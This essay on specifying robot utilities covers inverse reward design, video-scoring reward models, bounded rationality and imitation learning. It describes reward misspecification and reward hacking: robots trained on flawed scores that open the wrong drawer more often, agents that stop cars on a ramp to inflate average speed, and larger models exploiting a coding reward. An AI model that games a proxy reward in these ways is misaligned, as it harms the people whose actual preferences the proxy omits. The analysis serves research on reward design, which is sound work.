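Writing a reward is also human behaviour, so a robot can treat the reward as evidence of what its designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt paths. The engineer doesn't think of lava, so the reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the reward literally drives through any lava in its way.

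Their method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind. Let φ(ξ) list the features of a course of events, such as how much grass the robot crosses. Let w be the true weights on those features and w̃ the weights in the written reward. The assumption is then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β·E[w·φ(ξ)])

where E is the average over what the robot would do in the training environment if it followed w̃. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible w. Without lava in the training environment, a true reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it make the written reward equally likely. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from the designer's silence, and keeps whatever doubts it had.

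The exact calculation requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it by treating the written reward as a set of demonstrations. The robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under that reward, then applies inverse reinforcement learning as if someone had shown it that behaviour β times. In their simulated grid, the robot went round the lava. When two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree, it headed for a target that both identified.

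Doubt about the reward does not by itself make a robot cautious. Suppose the delivery robot sees that the door is open but the floor beyond it is wet, which never happened in the training building. The robot thinks it equally likely that the manager would subtract nothing or 0.3 for crossing a wet floor. Going through the doorway then has an expected utility of 0.85, compared with 0.8 for the detour, so a robot that maximises expected utility crosses the floor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added risk-averse planning to make their robot avoid such unfamiliar places. A robot that judged each route by the worst plausible reward would score the doorway at 0.7 and take the detour.

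The robot can also ask the manager. If the answer is "nothing", the robot goes through and gets 1, and if it is "0.3", the robot takes the detour and gets 0.8. The average is 0.9, so the answer is worth 0.05. This is the value of information again, except that the robot is now uncertain about the manager's preferences rather than the door.

The method depends on a good description of the designer's situation. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the robot must know which rewards the designer could have written and what behaviour each would have produced. The true reward must also be among the candidates, which is hard to ensure when it involves things that nobody thought of. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment and assumes that each depends only on the true reward and that environment. A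 designer who copied the first environment's reward into the second would break this assumption, and the robot would count one piece of evidence twice. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the true reward as unknown to the robot, but assumes that the written reward contains no information about the environment beyond what the true reward contains. A designer who tuned the reward to the place where the robot will work would break this assumption.

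### Reward models that watch video

By 2026 the most common way to learn a robot's reward was to train a *reward model*, a network that scores a video of the robot against an instruction. Training one requires examples of failure, but most collections of robot videos consist of successful demonstrations. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turned successes into failures in two ways. They kept a video and changed the instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos short, so that the task was only partly done. They used a vision-language model to check the new examples, and added real robot attempts that people had scored.

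The result was about 45,000 training examples, each with a score from 1, for no success, to 5, for perfect completion. Lee and colleagues trained two models on them, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and compared these with 20 other models on 2,831 examples that people had checked. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error, 0.665 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5 mini and 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained for robotics. The general models in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence of how their successors would perform. The winning model's errors were also uneven, averaging 1.394 points on videos of one two-armed robot.

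Lee and colleagues then used the scores to train a real robot arm, with 20 test trials for each entry in the table.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person watching | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that robots trained with more accurate reward models tended to be more successful, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and success.

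*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) added pairwise comparisons. Its model learns to estimate progress from successful demonstrations, on the assumption that a robot halfway through the video is halfway through the task. That assumption doesn't work for failed attempts, in which the robot may make progress and then lose it. For those, the model only has to learn which of two videos shows the task done better. Nobody has to label these pairs. Some contrast a success with a failure at the same task, others contrast videos of two different tasks, and a third kind includes a success played partly backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work.

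Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, as well as videos of people. They tested how well its final scores ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts, using a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect order. Training on progress alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The smaller RoboReward model scored 0.50. On a real arm, 45 minutes of training with Robometer raised success at one task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for the same RoboReward model. Liang and colleagues attributed the difference to RoboReward often giving its top score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and rewarded the mistake.

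In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) label the frames of successful videos by time alone, treating each later frame as closer to the goal. This lets them train on videos of people handling objects as well as videos of robots. The resulting progress scores improved a real robot's policy on all four tasks they tried. A video of a porter who carries the tray to the door, finds it shut and turns back would mislead such a model, because some later frames show the tray further from its destination.

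A progress score is also not yet a utility. RoboReward's rubric scores only the final state, so a tray delivered late would get the same 5 as one delivered promptly, unless the instruction mentioned time.

### Success and failure rising together

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) tested what robots learn when they train on these scores. The main task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The paper counted a *wrong-object failure* when the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 2 centimetres further and did not complete the task. A simulator recorded the drawers' true positions, which the reward models had no access to.

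The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues trained copies of it with different rewards, for 5,040 attempts each, and tested every copy in the same 512 situations. The table gives the average changes in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer with its published training method | +5.7 | +11.1 |
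| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both outcomes increased in all five Robometer runs. Three more runs with each of Robometer and true completion showed the same pattern. The policy, task and training method were identical, so the reward must have caused the difference. In a related experiment from another starting policy, Luo and colleagues followed individual situations through training. Across five runs, 302 attempts that had achieved little became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures.

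The effect also appeared on a real robot arm, with 120 trials per condition. Wrong-drawer openings rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training with true completion. The two trained groups differed by 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so the direction of the difference is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. Success also rose, from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the increase in wrong-drawer openings.

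### Why the usual checks passed

Engineers also check whether a reward model separates successes from failures. The standard measure is the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Robometer reached 0.850 on the initial policy's attempts. But of the 424 failures, 352 were attempts that achieved little, and Robometer separated these from successes with 0.914. On the 72 wrong-drawer failures it managed only 0.539. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by their shares of the failures:

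0.830 × 0.914 + 0.170 × 0.539 = 0.850

Good results on the easy cases therefore hid failures on the hard ones. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It recognised that a drawer was being opened but failed to check whether it was the drawer named in the instruction. Liang and colleagues, who developed Robometer, had found the same kind of fault in RoboReward.

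Luo and colleagues relate their result to work by Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025), who showed that a low training error in a learned reward does not guarantee low *regret*, the utility lost by not following the best policy. For example, suppose that in the training data the delivery robot abandons its tray in the corridor on one visit in a thousand. If the learned reward for this is 1.5 instead of 0, and is right for everything else, its average error is only 0.0015. But a robot that maximises this reward will abandon every tray and lose all of the 0.878 utility it could have earned per visit.

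This is consistent with the correlation Lee and colleagues found between accuracy and success. More accurate models can produce better robots overall even while a small group of wrongly scored cases grows during training. RoboReward 8B had the lowest error of the 22 models in their benchmark, yet it increased wrong-drawer openings at least as much as Robometer did.

### Predicting the failure

Training of this kind often rewards high scores while penalising the policy for moving away from its original behaviour. If α is the weight of that penalty and r(ξ) the score of a course of events, the ideal result is

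p_new(ξ) ∝ p_old(ξ)·exp(r(ξ)/α).

Training makes each course of events more or less common depending on its score. When the penalty is strong, a kind of outcome becomes more common if and only if its average score is above the average of everything it could replace. It can therefore become more common even if successes score higher.

On the drawer task, Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts together, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. If every attempt scored the average for its kind, then with α = 0.5 successes would rise from 17% to 30% of attempts, and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. After training, the measured shares were 27% and 25%, and attempts that achieve little had become less common.

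When optimisation is strong, only the very highest scores matter. In one of Luo and colleagues' more restricted experiments, wrong-drawer failures received the highest scores. These failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. An engineer would notice this at once but can miss the milder failure.

The rule needs only the scores of the initial policy, so Luo and colleagues could use it before training. They tested it on a second task, where the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and leave a decoy cube alone. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mostly replaced stacking the target, and the rule had to compare the scores for those two outcomes. It predicted trouble in one of three arrangements. Training with Robometer raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

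The rule gave the right answer in all nine main experiments, and seven of those predictions came before training. It requires someone to sort 120 to 512 attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, which a person could do from video. That person also has to think of the wrong object as a category, because the check would not have found the wrong drawer if nobody had counted it separately.

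### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues repaired the reward without collecting labels. After each simulated attempt, they moved every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, rendered the images again, and had Robometer score the new images. A robot that had opened the upper drawer then appeared to have moved nothing, and the average score for such attempts fell from 0.61 to 0.19.

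With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points, almost the same as with true completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong stacks disappeared. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. Re-rendering the images without moving anything back did not help. Giving a score of zero whenever another object moved did not help either, because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers and lost their reward too.

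The repair requires a simulator, and the evidence for it covers two tasks. The repair also assumes that anything the instruction doesn't mention should not affect the score. That is right for a drawer that the robot opened by mistake. But if the delivery robot knocked over a patient's glass on its way to the bedside table, the new images would show the glass standing upright, and the reward model could not penalise the accident.

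## Robots that do not compute an expected utility

The delivery robot at the door could run a two-line program that sends it through if the sensor reads "open" and along the detour if it reads "shut". This program contains no prior, belief or utility, yet it scores 0.878 per visit, the same as when the robot calculates expected utility. Whether the three-part description fits such a robot depends on how one interprets the description.

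The description can serve as a *design standard*. The designer writes down a utility and compares programs by the average utility they achieve, regardless of how they work internally. It can also serve as an *as-if account*, meaning that the robot behaves as a maximiser of some utility would. The two-line robot behaves like a maximiser for any detour utility between 0.226 and 0.913. Or the description can be a *claim about the program*, that it stores probabilities and utilities and computes with them, which is false of the two-line robot.

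In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian use the description as a design standard. They define utility over whole histories of the world and treat it as "external to the agent and its environment". The utility defines the problem the designer must solve, but the robot's program need not represent it.

Hager and Durrant-Whyte need only the design standard too, although their wording often suggests more. They accept ad hoc decision rules, provided someone tests them against an objective in simulation. For a program that fills gaps in a knowledge base, they would specify the information and the loss in decision-theoretic terms and then build the program out of rules. They also call team theory "our analog of a computational theory". The term "computational theory" comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated what a system computes, and why, from the algorithm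 that computes it.

They had good reason not to require a robot to compute an expected utility. They call the single-agent form too naive and general, and cite *bounded rationality*, the idea that limited computing resources restrict which problems one agent can solve. This idea is hard to reconcile with their opening assumption that goal and information fully determine behaviour, because a slow computer and a fast one can have the same goal and readings and still act differently. To address the limit on computing resources, they divided the work among a team, though planning for a team can be far harder than planning for one robot. The pursuit game could not test this solution because it did not penalise slow decision methods.

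### When the best action costs too much to find

The economist Herbert Simon, who developed the idea of bounded rationality, distinguishes in *From substantive to procedural rationality* between behaviour that suits a goal and behaviour that results from suitable deliberation. A theory of the first kind can prescribe an action that nobody is able to find. Simon's example is the travelling salesman, who wants the shortest round trip through a list of cities. A robot that visits twenty rooms and returns to the kitchen has about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ possible round trips, and checking a billion of them per second would take 38 years. Better algorithms can handle twenty rooms, but prescribing the best action is still no use when no procedure can find it with the time and computing power available.

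Simon's alternative is *satisficing*. The decision maker sets an aspiration level, searches, and takes the first option that reaches it. The level rises when good options are plentiful and falls when they are scarce. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) adds that one can also satisfice by finding the exact optimum of a simplified model. He had helped plan a factory's production this way. The planners assumed quadratic costs, which made the best rule linear and easy to compute. They expected the resulting decisions to be good enough, even though they did not think the real costs were quadratic. So a loss chosen for mathematical convenience can be sensible, if someone also checks the approximation.

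One reply is that a rational agent should maximise expected utility minus the utility lost by deliberating, as the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971. Simon accepted that the problem can be written this way, but objected that the agent would then have to estimate the losses and gains from further search in a situation already too complex for it.

The door example shows both the reply and the objection. Suppose the robot can analyse its camera image in two ways. A quick check takes 3 seconds and is as reliable as the usual sensor, while a slow analysis takes 90 seconds and is always right. Each minute of delay lowers the utility by 0.04, the same rate as a five-minute detour that lowers it by 0.2.

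| Program | Utility before delay | Average thinking time | Utility after delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the detour without looking | 0.800 | 0 s | 0.800 |
| Quick check only | 0.878 | 3 s | 0.876 |
| Slow analysis only | 0.940 | 90 s | 0.880 |
| Quick check, then slow analysis after "open" | 0.926 | 65 s | 0.883 |

The time spent on the slow analysis lowers the robot's expected utility by 0.06. If the quick check reads "open", the slow analysis adds 0.070 by catching doors that are actually shut, so the robot should run it. If the quick check reads "shut", the slow analysis adds only 0.045, so the robot should skip it and take the detour. Choosing this way beats running the slow analysis alone by less than 0.003, which is worth about four seconds. If the robot needs five seconds to decide whether to continue thinking, it would do better to run the slow analysis alone.

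### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by moving the optimisation from the robot to its designer. An agent is *bounded optimal* if it runs the program

l_opt = the l in L_M that maximises V(l, M, E)

where M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs that run on it, and V is the average utility of the histories that program l produces on M in the environments E. Thinking time needs no separate entry, because whatever happens while the robot thinks is already in the history. At the door, the designer can work out the table once and install the program in the last row. The robot then earns 0.883 without ever reasoning about its own reasoning.

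Chess illustrates bounded optimality. A program that searches every line to the end finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them has the best expected tournament results, though nobody knows which. A bounded-optimal program therefore always exists, even when no program can play perfectly in the time allowed, but a designer with limited time still has to find it.

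Russell and Subramanian find the best program for some simple cases. One is an automatic mail sorter that has to route each letter before the next arrives. They consider programs that run a fixed list of procedures, each with a known running time and quality. If every second of delay lowers the utility by the same amount, the best program runs only the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the loss from its delay. Of the first three programs in the table, the slow analysis is best when each minute of delay subtracts 0.04, and the quick check is best when each minute subtracts more than about 0.043. The program in the last row is not among those they consider, because it chooses its next step based on an intermediate result. Which program is bounded optimal therefore depends on which programs the designer allows.

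An uncertain deadline changes which computation the robot should run. Suppose delay does not reduce utility until a nurse needs the corridor, which is equally likely to happen at any moment in the next three minutes. The robot must then act immediately on the best answer it has, or take the detour if it has none. The expected utility is 0.877 with the quick check alone, 0.870 with the slow analysis alone, and 0.907 if the robot runs one after the other.

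Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, limit information processing instead of time. Their agent starts from a habit q, a fixed probability for each action, and may depart from it only so far. The best it can do after observing w is

P(a | w) ∝ q(a) · exp(β · U(a, w))

where β grows with its capacity. At β = 0 it follows its habit, and as β increases it comes close to full maximisation. With no habit either way, this is the formula for a porter who makes mistakes. With β = 10 and a habit of taking the detour nine times in ten, the delivery robot would go through on only 26% of "open" readings, instead of the porter's 76%. The formula still contains the utility of every action, so it describes the effect of a limit on thinking better than it describes a cheap way to think.

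### Robots made of behaviours

In 1986, the year of Hager and Durrant-Whyte's paper, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*. Brooks's robot had no central model of its surroundings and no stated utility. Each layer of its control system connected sensors to motors and produced a complete behaviour. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things. The next made it wander by choosing a new heading from time to time, and a third sent it towards distant places that looked reachable. The lower layers kept running, but higher layers could override parts of them.

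A delivery robot of this kind could do without a door sensor. One layer heads for the doorway, another stops the robot in front of anything solid, and a third turns it round after it stops so that it uses the other corridor. If turning back at a shut door has utility 0.6, as it did with the safety filter, this robot averages a utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88 per visit. That is slightly more than the 0.878 for a robot that has a door sensor and applies Bayes' rule but cannot stop in time. Brooks's position looks quite reasonable here, and Russell and Subramanian deliberately allow for it by judging an agent first by what it does.

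A decision theorist can accept all this and still ask when the layers are a good design. If the door were open on only three visits in ten, the same robot's expected utility would be 0.72, less than if it always took the detour, and its layers would not detect the change. Adding a door sensor would raise the original 0.88 to 0.914, but to decide whether to add one, the designer needs the frequencies and utilities that the robot does not use. The order of the layers also expresses a preference, since a robot that always stops for obstacles will be late whenever a curtain blows across the corridor.

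### Robots that copy people

Many current robots also act without a stated utility, for a different reason. Engineers train vision-language-action models mainly by imitation, from recordings in which people steer a robot through a task. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe such a model with about 5 billion parameters, built by the company Physical Intelligence. Its training maximises, approximately,

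E_D[log π(a | o, C)]

where D is the collection of recordings, a is a short run of recorded movements, o is what the robot had recently observed, and C is the prompt, which includes the instruction. The formula rewards the model for making the recorded movements probable. It contains no term for whether those movements were any good.

A robot trained by imitation copies how often its demonstrators choose each action. Suppose it learns from porters who go through on 76% of "open" readings and almost never on "shut". If it copies them perfectly, its average utility is 0.858 per visit, compared with 0.878 if it always went through on "open". Small errors can also take a robot into situations that its recordings don't cover, where it makes further errors. Practice alone doesn't help. As Physical Intelligence explains, a robot that copied its own past attempts would learn to repeat its mistakes,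 so its training must also indicate which attempts were better.

### Where the utility comes in

The simplest signal is a filter that keeps the successful attempts and discards the rest. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) surveys several systems that do this. One of them, SOAR, used a vision-language model to label attempts as successes, and retraining on those attempts improved the robot even though only 63% of them had actually succeeded. Another, SUDD, treated failed tries followed by a success in the same run as part of the successful attempt, and kept them so the robot could learn to recover. Without the retries, its average success rate fell from 67.0% to 32.2%.

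Such a filter works like a goal, a utility with only two values. If the engineers discard every run with a spilled tray, they discard 8.7% of the trips through the doorway after an "open" reading and none of the detours. A robot that copies the remaining runs goes through the doorway after 74% of "open" readings instead of 76%. Nobody has told the robot to avoid the doorway, but if it keeps practising and the engineers keep filtering its runs, the share falls to about 17% after thirty rounds.

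Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, also take time into account. After learning by imitation, their robot practises, and each attempt is labelled a success or a failure. From this label they construct a reward of −1 for every step, 0 at a successful end, and −C_fail at a failed one, where C_fail is a large constant. A second network learns to predict the total reward still to come. An action counts as good if what follows is sufficiently better than that network predicted. The policy trains on both good and bad actions, each labelled as such in text, and at run time the robot receives the "good" label. Corrections by a human expert always count as good.

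This was enough to more than double the number of successful completions per hour on some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, and to roughly halve the failure rate. The success label contains most of the preferences. In one experiment, a folded shirt counted as a success only if its collar faced up. The constant C_fail also matters. Suppose the delivery robot takes one step per second, so that a detour adds 300 steps. A C_fail of 1,500 makes a spill as bad as five detours, which agrees with the utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0. At 15,000, a policy that maximised this reward would go through the door only if the probability that it was open were above 0.98, and one "open" reading would never be enough. Amin and colleagues choose the constant so that failed attempts get low values, which is a looser requirement than matching somebody's trade-off between delay and failure.

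Others take their training signal from a model that predicts what the robot's actions will look like. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), reinforcement learning with feedback from such a model raised the average success rate on four real tasks from 43.4% after imitation learning to 75.1%.

Ai and colleagues instead put the judgement into the prompt. People score the quality of recorded attempts from 1 to 5 and mark mistakes, and the length of each attempt shows its speed. Because the prompt includes these labels, the model learns from poor attempts as well as good ones. At run time the robot receives a request for high quality, high speed and no mistakes. The training data included experience from robots that had practised with the success-and-time reward. According to the company's announcement, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the general model matched the success of those specialists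 on laundry, espresso and boxes. The model imitates examples shaped by a utility, but it need not calculate that utility when it acts.

The origin of the preferences can be even harder to trace. Dong and colleagues report that in 2026 general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5, issued low-level commands directly to robots without any change to the models' weights. The evaluations don't show whether the models had been trained on robot data. An engineer who uses such a model can state a utility and measure the robot against it, but may have no way of knowing what the training rewarded.

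### Any behaviour maximises something

The as-if account needs no access to the program or its training, so it seems to avoid these difficulties, but it rules out nothing, because every robot behaves as if it maximised some utility over histories. One such utility is 1 for every history that the robot would in fact produce and 0 for all others. No other behaviour can score higher, so the robot is perfectly rational by Russell and Subramanian's definition. This is true even of a robot that drives in circles round the kitchen until its battery is flat.

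Describing a robot as maximizing expected utility starts to rule out some behavior when the utility may depend only on what happens to the tray. For example, the perverse robot takes the detour on "open" and tries the doorway on "shut". If a tray delivered promptly is worth 1 and a spilled tray 0, the detour would have to be worth at least 0.913 to explain the first choice and at most 0.226 to explain the second, so no value explains both. But if a spilled tray is worth 1 and a prompt one 0, a detour worth 0.5 explains both choices. We therefore also need other evidence about which outcomes are better, for instance from asking the manager.

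The same utility then has to hold in new circumstances. In a building where the door is open on 99% of visits, the probability that it is open is still 0.925 after a "shut" reading. Every detour value that fits the two-line robot's behaviour in the first building is below 0.913, so a maximiser with any of those utilities would go through on either reading. The two-line robot still takes the detour after "shut", so the as-if account of it fails. The account also needs a rule for how the robot's beliefs follow from what it has observed. Without that rule, beliefs could vary as freely as utilities, and no observation could count against the account. Here, for example, one could save it by supposing that the robot still assigns the old probability of 0.7 to an open door.

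Some behaviour cannot show whether a robot maximises expected utility, because robots with other decision rules would behave the same way. If the detour is blocked, for example, any robot that delivers its tray must use the doorway, whatever its program. Simon cites a similar result from the economist Gary Becker, who showed that people following many different decision rules, including irrational ones, tend to buy less of something when its price rises, because the price changes what they can afford. Falling demand is therefore poor evidence that people maximise utility.

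Simon also rejected the economist Milton Friedman's argument that one can test the assumption of maximising only by its predictions about markets. Researchers can watch, second by second, how people make decisions. With a robot, engineers can also read the program, and the two-line program contains no utility. They can't read a network of 5 billion parameters in that way, but they can change how often the door is open, let the robot experience the change, and see whether it responds differently to the same sensor reading.

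## Is the utility the hardest part to specify?

Changing how often the door is open can show whether a robot maximises some utility, but not whether that utility is the right one. Hager and Durrant-Whyte thought that determining the utility was perhaps the most crucial task, but they did not argue that it was also the hardest. An argument for that stronger claim needs five premises:

1. Engineers can check a model of the sensors against measurements.
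2. They can check the list of feasible actions by having the robot try them.
3. The utility stands for somebody's preferences, and no instrument reads those off.
4. People's behaviour, and the rewards they write down, fit many different utilities.
5. Better sensing and greater ability do not correct a wrong utility, and may lead to more harm.

If all five are true, a mistake in the utility is harder to find than a mistake elsewhere, and it remains as robots improve.

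### Checking the sensors and the actions

An engineer can check the door sensor by looking at the door and writing down what the sensor reads. After 100 visits to an open door, the estimated chance of an "open" reading has a standard error of only 3 percentage points. The robot needs much less accuracy than that, because its best choices are the same whenever this chance is above about 0.35, if the other figures stay the same.

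The measurements apply only to the conditions in which the engineer took them. Hager and Durrant-Whyte thought it unlikely that engineers would know the size of a sensor's errors exactly in most real situations. Suppose the evening sun shines on the door and raises the chance of a false "open" from 0.2 to 0.6. After an "open" reading, the probability that the door is open is now only 0.778, so the robot should take the detour, but it still calculates 0.913 and drives on. Spills triple, from 6 to 18 per 100 visits, so anyone who counts them will notice that the sensor model is wrong.

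Trials can check actions in the same way, although ruling out rare failures takes many trials. If the robot drives through an open doorway 50 times without touching the frame, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A robot that accepts free-form instructions has no finite list of actions to try, and some failures are too expensive to provoke on purpose. Still, people can see the result of each trial, so the first two premises are true for the conditions that engineers test.

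### Preferences have no outside standard

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, judge an agent by a *performance measure* that "some authority" outside the agent imposes. In one of their examples, a robot that vacuums a floor is judged by the amount of dirt it cleans up, so a clever robot can bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly remove it. Weighing the dirt accurately would not solve this problem, because the owner wanted a clean floor, which is harder to measure.

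Asking a manager to choose between gambles is also a measurement, but there is no independent standard to check it against. When two door sensors disagree, somebody can look at the door. If the manager's answers put the utility of a late tray at 0.8 on Monday and 0.93 on Friday, the only further evidence is what the manager says or does next. The difference matters because the robot should use its sensor if the utility is 0.8 but ignore it if the utility is 0.93.

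The fourth premise is also true. Many utilities fit the same behaviour, and Booth and colleagues found that even trained people often write rewards whose best policy fails. But this ambiguity may do little damage, because one question to the manager may settle the robot's choice, and the greater danger is that nobody thinks of a question that needs asking.

### A better robot with the wrong utility

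Suppose the doorway leads through a ward where patients are asleep, and the manager would subtract 0.3 for waking them. Going through an open door is then worth 0.7 to the manager, less than the detour's 0.8. The designer did not think of this, so the robot's utility for going through is still 1. The table shows the expected utility per visit of four robots that all follow the written utility.

| Robot | By the written utility | By the manager's utility |
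|---|---|---|
| No door sensor | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Usual sensor | 0.878 | 0.689 |
| Usual sensor and an arm that opens doors | 0.894 | 0.612 |
| Perfect sensor, no arm | 0.940 | 0.730 |

The usual sensor adds 0.078 to the written utility but takes 0.111 from the manager's, because the robot without a sensor always took the detour and woke nobody. Adding the arm lowers the manager's utility further, since the robot then heads for the ward on every visit. A perfect sensor is better than the usual one because it prevents spills, but the manager would still prefer the robot with no sensor.

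In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) looked for this effect in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine wrong rewards, trained agents on them, and scored the agents by the true rewards. They varied the agents' ability, mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger.

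For five of the nine wrong rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly at a certain size. In one simulation, cars joined a highway from a ramp, and the agent controlled some of them. The true reward favoured short journeys, but the agent was rewarded for high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge the cars into the traffic. Larger ones stopped them on the ramp, which raised the average speed because the far more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a similar threshold in a coding environment, where only models above a certain size visibly exploited the reward.

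Other improvements did not help either. In a traffic simulation, finer control of the cars' acceleration left the wrong reward about the same and lowered the true one. In the COVID simulation, more testing gave the agent a better view of infections, but the true reward, which included a political cost that the agent's reward ignored, fell slightly.

Nine hand-picked examples of wrong rewards suggest that leaving something out is more dangerous than giving it the wrong weight, though they cannot establish a rate. Four of them had the right attributes with the wrong weights. Larger networks did harm with only one of these, although longer training did harm with another. The other five replaced an attribute, ignored one, or measured it on only part of the road, and larger networks did harm with four of them. Checking whether the wrong and intended rewards usually rise and fall together would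 have given little warning, because in most cases they did.

The insulin case also illustrates the third premise. Its "wrong" reward was a medical measure of the patient's risk, and its "true" reward was the expected cost of treatment, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. Larger networks lowered the risk but used so much insulin that the total cost rose. This is a failure only if the patient would rather save the money than reduce the risk, and a glucose monitor can't measure that preference.

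### When the utility leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves how bad such omissions can become. In its model, people care about L attributes of the world, and their utility U rises with each one. The robot's utility rises with only J of them, where J is less than L. Limited resources prevent the robot from raising all the attributes indefinitely.

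If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute that its utility omits is at its lowest possible level in that state. If one were higher, the robot could still reduce it a little to gain more of an attribute that its utility includes.

A small example shows how the robot can reach that state. Suppose the manager cares about promptness p and quiet q, with U = p + q, and resources limit them to p² + q² ≤ 100. The robot's own utility counts only p, and it starts at p = 6 and q = 8, where U is 14. As the robot raises p, U first rises slightly, to 14.14 when p and q are both about 7.07, so a manager who checked only during this rise would see an improvement. U then falls to 10, where p is 10 and q is 0.

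Here the harm is limited because quiet cannot fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is about unlimited harm. Its central condition is that, for every number u, the set of possible states with U ≥ u is compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or brings U below u. By the theorem, this condition holds exactly when fully optimising any incomplete utility eventually brings U below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough.

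A robot choosing between two corridors can't push anything to such an extreme, so the theorem is a warning about much more powerful machines. The theorem also assumes that the robot's utility never changes. If people can replace the utility at regular intervals, they can name the attributes that matter most at the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this gives steady improvement as long as some attributes matter more than others, the robot wastes no resources, and it changes the world slowly enough for people to react. People must also remain able to change the utility.

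Another remedy is for the robot to leave unchanged every attribute that its utility omits. If the utility is suitably written, any increase in it is then a real gain, but the robot would have to protect many things that nobody has listed.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves that a safe utility must contain at least D/p bits of information about what people want. D increases with how far acceptable performance exceeds what an agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary utility. For each outcome, a capable agent has some chance, averaged over environments, of bringing it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these chances.

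The bound depends heavily on these two numbers. If optimising an arbitrary utility gives a value of about 0.01 and acceptable performance is 0.5, D is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the utility must contain 2.3 million bits, which would fit in 300 kilobytes. The paper predicts that an impossible amount of information will be needed because it assumes that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that a safe utility may have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

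The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. An extension lets outcomes within a group share a value, but one group's value still gives no information about another's. This is implausible for trays, because anyone who knows how bad a 5-minute delay is can make a good guess about a 6-minute one. Even on the paper's account, designers can usually patch any single failure once they know about it. The paper also contains a proof that, under mild conditions, an agent of limited ability can improve on the starting point even when its utility contains little information.

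### Abilities that help

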